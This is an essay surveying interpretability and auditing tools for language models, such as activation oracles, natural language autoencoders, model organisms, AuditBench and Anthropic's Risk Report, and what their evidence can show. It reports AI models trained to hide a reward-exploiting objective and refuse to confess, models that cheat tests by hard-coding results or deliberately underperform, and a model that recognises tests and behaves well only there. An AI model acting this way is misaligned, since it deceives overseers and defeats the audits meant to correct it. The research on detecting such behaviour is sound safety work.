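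An auditor can ask an oracle directly whether the model represents a risk to the fetal kidneys, but the question itself gives the oracle material for a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, and better training might help. Denamganaï's 19% also comes from a limited use of an oracle, since it was asked only to describe the text and read a layer it hadn't been trained on.

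Verbalizers and oracles are language models with their own medical knowledge. If the activation represented only "NSAID" and "late pregnancy", either tool could add "fetal kidneys". An auditor would then attribute the tool's inference to the studied model. One check would be to edit the studied model so that it wrongly associated a drug with the liver, leave the tool unchanged, and see which organ appears in the tool's output.

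The methods also give conflicting answers. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation* compared them on whether a model recognised that it was being tested. A model asked directly sometimes failed to recognise the situation, an activation-based method could answer about the wrong source, and an NLA sometimes gave no clue. Agreement between the methods would only mildly support a claim, because they all rely on closely related language models.

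### Whether an influence changed the answer

Claim B requires more than the presence of an influence, and several studies have tested whether descriptions provide the additional information needed. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right option, then a final one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. A correct answer this time meant that the mark had misled the model, while the same mistake meant that the mark had made no difference. A judge then had to use the NLA's description to tell the two cases apart.

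Performance on this task stopped improving after early training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

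Other evidence suggests that the network's activations contain information that the descriptions leave out. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, while the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood found that descriptions may mention an influence without revealing whether it changed the outcome. On one dataset, a probe using a single dimension scored 0.765 and the descriptions scored 0.577, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a sentence saying the influence had changed the answer didn't help the reconstructor any more than adding one saying it hadn't, so training didn't reward the verbalizer for stating which was true.

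The probes had an advantage because their training labels came from runs with and without the hint. So when researchers can rerun the model without a consideration, the rerun is better evidence of whether that consideration affected the decision than a description of the model's internal activity.

### Asking the model for its own weights

A model can also simply explain itself. Its explanation is usually hard to grade, because nobody knows the true weights behind its decisions. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues got around this in their 2025 paper *Self-Interpretability* by choosing the weights themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, for example between two flats, according to randomly generated preferences. The rule had the form

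value = w₁ × (natural light) + w₂ × (quiet) + w₃ × (size) + …,

and the model learned to pick the option with the higher value. The training examples contained only the options and the right choice. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

The reported weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights the models had learned to use, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The training examples never stated these weights, so the models couldn't have copied them. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for some kinds of choice, the correlation for other kinds rose to about 0.75. Reports also improved for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, which suggests that the models had learned more than a set of answers.

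This is the only method here that produces a sign and a size for each consideration, as claim B requires. But a correlation of 0.75 means that the reports account for only about 56% of the variation in the true weights (0.75² ≈ 0.56), so some individual weights could be far off. The researchers also supplied the list of attributes, and ratings of light, quiet and size can't show a tendency to choose whichever flat comes first.

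The rules were simple sums, and the models had no incentive to misreport them. In the ibuprofen case, a model might report that harm to the fetus mattered most because a good assistant would be expected to say so. To check the report, a researcher would vary the harm, the legal risk and the woman's apparent expectations across many questions, estimate each factor's weight from the answers, and compare those weights with what the model reported.

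### Using the words as a starting point

Suppose the Jacobian lens shows "kidney" and "danger" as the model reads the woman's question, an NLA describes concern about a painkiller late in pregnancy, and the model itself cites the fetus. This would be reasonable evidence that the model represented the risk in some form, but it wouldn't identify the parts of the network that claim A requires. The lens gives a direction for "kidney" at a particular layer, but not the neurons and attention heads that produce it or the weights that store the fact. With an NLA, researchers can't even tell which aspect of the activation led to a given phrase.

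For claim B, neither a word's place in the readout nor the number of times an NLA repeats it shows how much it mattered in the decision. Legal caution may be missing from all three texts because it played no part, because no single word expresses it, or because the model applies it without representing it in a form these tools can read. The researcher would still have to swap "kidney" for another organ, vary the risk in the prompt, and measure how much z changes.

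## Checking the tools against known answers, and how much evidence is enough

Nobody has a correct list of the considerations behind the ibuprofen answer, so researchers can't check a tool's full account against one. To measure how often a tool is wrong, they need networks whose contents they already know.

Researchers can build a network with known workings without training it. They write a short program, such as one that counts how often a word has occurred, and translate it directly into the weights of a small transformer. Because they know what every attention head and neuron does, they can check whether a tool finds each step and whether it reports steps that don't exist. The toy model that exposed a flaw in cross-layer transcoders served the same purpose. But these networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool could work on a network where each part has one job and fail on a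 model that spreads each fact over many neurons.

A *model organism* is more realistic but less transparent. Researchers take an ordinary language model, train it further until it has a chosen property, and ask someone who doesn't know the property to find it. The researchers know the property but not which components implement it, so model organisms are a better test of claims about what influences a model's decisions (claim B) than of claims about which parts represent what (claim A).

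### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published the results of an *auditing game*. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earned reward, and to conceal that this was its objective. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

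The game showed that people can find a hidden motive without knowing in advance what to look for. It gives only a rough idea of how often they would succeed, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same teams can't play again, since they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

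### Success rates by tool

AuditBench uses an AI agent in place of the human teams, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method only showed the model good responses, while the stricter one, KTO, also penalised confessions.

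The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. It ended by making ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
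| Continuing from a forced opening, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour test | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

A second model wrote a wide range of prompts for the three best tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Tools that read or change activations helped on some models and hurt on others, depending on how the model had been trained. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations with the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training. The hardest group was the models trained on example conversations with the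 stricter training. The average success rate on these was 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Tools often found relevant evidence that the investigator agent failed to use. In one case, the behaviour under investigation was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty produced false confessions of faults, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

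The tools did better on a case about AI regulation, in which some models gave sceptical answers about regulation only when discussing specific legislation. For the document-trained model with the milder training, ordinary chat revealed this behaviour in one of 16 runs. The number rose to eight with sparse autoencoder features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two prompt-writing tools.

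These success rates depend on both the tool and the investigator. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a better investigator might get more out of the same features. In the terms used earlier for features, the benchmark also measures recall but not precision. All 56 models have a hidden behavior, so it can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none, and a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. The trial in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to an AI auditor also had a planted motive, so its success rates don't show how often the auditor would report a motive that wasn't there.

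### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

A tool's score on model organisms is useful only if it carries over to properties that arise in ordinary training. Planted properties may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others, who found that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Simple techniques could reveal what some document-trained models had learned from. A tendency that a model picked up gradually from millions of texts might not produce such a readable change.

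Careless training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that showed the same planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens showed words related to the behaviour more often in the model that still conversed normally. Across 19 such models, the lens's success correlated with scores on a general knowledge exam (0.76) and with conversation quality (0.61).

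The researchers also retrained 80 published models that followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The new method, DPO, taught each model to prefer one response to another instead of simply imitating examples. Retraining recovered much of the lost conversational ability and made the models' written reasoning harder to distinguish from the original model's. The logit lens became more useful for recovering the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. A low score on a damaged model is therefore weak evidence against a tool, although this result doesn't prove that the damage caused the lens to fail.

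Wang and colleagues went on to plant three biases in medical reasoning. One set of models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favoured low doses for Asian patients. To confirm that a bias was in place, the researchers compared two rates:

r = share of cases with the trigger in which the model chooses the biased answer,

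r_c = the same share after removing the trigger from those cases.

If a model chose rheumatoid arthritis in 80% of cases about women and in 15% of the same cases with the patient's sex left out, the patient's sex would account for the 65-percentage-point difference. This consideration was planted, its direction and size are known, and it is in the same field as the ibuprofen question. An auditor again tended to be better at finding the biases in models that more closely resembled the original in other respects.

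One way to keep that resemblance is to average the weights of the two models:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained.

The model has the full bias and all the damage when q is 1, and neither when q is 0. Wang and colleagues look for a value in between that keeps enough of the bias while restoring most of the original abilities.

Even a natural-looking model organism acquired its property through deliberate training on one subject, and the version from before that training is usually available. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the earlier version. This works less well for a property that developed during the original training, because there is no finished model without it to compare. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour best matches future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

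Sometimes the answer is also known for a natural property. When Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, the tools pointed to faulty training examples as a possible cause, and researchers then found those examples. But this kind of confirmation is available only when an investigation succeeds, so it can't show how many natural properties the tools miss.

### What it takes to show that nothing else counted

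One good demonstration is enough to show that harm to the fetus counted against a yes, whatever else went on in the network. Showing that nothing else counted requires an account of everything else, because a single overlooked influence would make that claim false.

High reconstruction scores can easily give the impression that such an account exists. Suppose a dictionary of features reproduces 95% of the variation in a model's activations, averaged over a large body of text. Suppose also that the model represents legal caution on one token in 10,000, where it makes up a fifth of the variation. If the dictionary left out legal caution entirely, its average score would fall by

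0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002,

or 0.002 percentage points. The missing 5% has room for 2,500 omissions of this size (0.05 / 0.00002). A dictionary that reproduced 99.9% would still have room for 50. The score would be almost the same with or without legal caution, even though legal caution might decide the ibuprofen answer.

Researchers can avoid the averaging by measuring the error on the ibuprofen question itself. They would then know how much of the activity the dictionary missed there, but not what the missed part was or whether it mattered. The swaps with the Jacobian lens showed that the size of a part of the activity is a poor guide to its influence.

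In a more direct test, the researchers keep the components named in the explanation, set all the others to their average values, and check whether the model still answers "avoid". But an explanation that named only harm to the fetus would pass this test even if legal caution were also enough on its own to produce that answer. The opposite test is to disable only the components for harm. If the model still advises against ibuprofen, something else may have been sufficient too, or other parts of the network may have compensated. If it now approves the drug, no other consideration was enough by itself on this question, although others may have contributed.

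Audits that find nothing also support only limited claims. Suppose one in ten models has a hidden objective, and an audit would reveal it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has a hidden objective is still

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

With a detection rate of 22%, it is about 8%. These rates are close to AuditBench's results for its best tool and for its hardest group of models. The clean audit is useful in both cases, but in the second it barely lowers the initial 10%.

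Studies in the field use different standards of evidence, so their claims are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues therefore propose a common framework that evaluates a mechanistic claim on five dimensions, with a single protocol for applying them together. Several dimensions are useful because a single score can hide an important weakness. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. This confidence is especially dangerous when the claim is that a network does not take something into account, because readers have no reason to look for a consideration that the explanation omits.

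### The Deep Blue standard

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set the highest standard. They write that Deep Blue's builders could have said that a number meant one thing "and nothing else", and predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's play. They contrast this complete knowledge with that of a biochemist who thinks that a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. Most findings about language models are closer to the biochemist's.

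They guess that the field has come between 1/5,000 and 1/50 of the way to what the big problems in AI require. They also guess, without having calculated it, that the field has less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. Both estimates predate the neuron studies and text-translating tools of 2026, which narrow the gap but don't close it. Even if most neurons have one main job, as Cammarata argues, knowing that job doesn't tell us everything a neuron means.

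Showing that a network does not represent something requires knowing what each of its numbers represents, and that it represents nothing else. If every number in a medical assistant had a complete and known meaning, someone could check that none of them represented the wish to please the patient. Showing that the assistant took harm to the fetus into account requires much less. If the builders of a chess program could explain one move and little else, their understanding would be poor by engineering standards, but their explanation of that move could still be correct.

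Yudkowsky and Soares once advised a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability research if the foundation could work out how, and they would still give that advice. But they warn that reading an AI's thoughts would not automatically let anyone change them.

### Judging tools by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer treats complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging tools by *proxy tasks*. These are measurable tasks on today's models, such as finding the hidden objective of a model organism, that stand in for a more distant goal.

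Their main example comes from Anthropic's standard pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years.

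The researchers understood little of what else the model was doing, but they didn't need to for their purpose. The experiment is good evidence that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions. It doesn't show that the corrected 8% is the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and may have had side effects.

Nanda and colleagues similarly learned more from concrete tasks than from general measures of quality. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely these reproduced activations. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how low the error had to be, or what it meant to reduce the error without eliminating it. Testing on tasks showed, for example, that their prediction that classifiers built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better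 was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as representations of whether the model has learned facts about a person.

The calculation about legal caution supports their criticism of reconstruction scores. But success at a task is also incomplete evidence that a tool works, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically.

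*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a stronger objection. Interpretability tools require a lot of resources, and under this approach they compete with methods that use only inputs and outputs. Research then survives only if it beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. For example, someone who looked only at AuditBench's success rates would keep the prompt-writing tools and abandon learned features, even though prompting cannot identify the parts that claim A is about.

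Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can be about understanding. For example, researchers can use their explanation to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving, and then try it. For the ibuprofen answer, someone who thinks fetal risk drove the advice could predict how the model will respond to a new drug with an unusual safety record. That would test the explanation more severely than a readable diagram does, but only for the considerations the researcher has thought of.

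### Whether a full explanation could exist

Other critics doubt that a complete explanation exists. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. The essay suggests that if this were possible, the model could have been much simpler.

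A shorter description also has to omit something, and it first omits the rare cases that follow no general rule, which often matter most for safety. For example, the summary "the model warns against NSAIDs late in pregnancy" might be accurate for thousands of questions but omit the exception for low-dose aspirin.

The essay argues for studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracing each molecule. It favours looking for patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to change behaviour. In May 2025, it also described the returns on mechanistic research up to then as roughly nonexistent, but some later results, such as the discovery of the faulty Russian examples, are hard to reconcile with that assessment.

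The argument about length is strong against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one decision, because most of the information in a model is irrelevant to whether a pregnant woman should take ibuprofen. An explanation of the whole model could also be the length of an encyclopedia, if people could look up the part they needed.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, still defends full understanding as the goal. It compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

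According to the essay, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding that the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones, on which there has been clear progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Their explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

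The new explanations also pass a harder test, in which the researchers replace every part of the model outside the explanation with its average value over general text. However, the explanations come from models the team trained from scratch to have few connections, and randomly chosen parts of those models are much less readable than those in the published explanations. The author hopes to build a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, and expects its lessons to help with larger ones.

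In a comment on the essay, one reader argues that even this wouldn't give perfect answers. To answer any question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which would require understanding the whole model. The same reader once hoped that strong but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the model's answer. Another reader asks whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each kind of input but none that holds for all of them. If so, a sound explanation of the ibuprofen answer could fail for the same question in a different language.

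Supporters of the ambitious goal reply that, in the long run, developers who use a partial tool to detect bad behaviour and then train against it will reward models for hiding that behaviour from the tool. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This is a reason to continue the research, but it doesn't make any present explanation more complete.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models into readable parts and describe how those parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well.

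One reason for the change is concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Besides the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor deployed models. Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence on natural language autoencoders, which often get the theme of an activation right and the details wrong. A monitor with those faults can still be a valuable additional check because it can catch real problems, but the absence of an alert doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

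### What Anthropic's evidence could rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a claim of absence about whole models, arguing that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely in the models it covers. It cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. For each line on its own, the report concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

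Several independent pieces of modest evidence can together support a strong conclusion. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 10 and each line of evidence divides them by three. Four independent lines would reduce the odds to 1 to 810. But if all four depended on models behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere, and that assumption failed, they could provide little more evidence than a single line, leaving the odds at about 1 to 30. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

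In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

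The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it. METR distinguished between a model's ability to do catastrophic harm and its aims. Evidence that a model couldn't do such harm if it tried gives little information about its aims, and that evidence will weaken as models become more capable.
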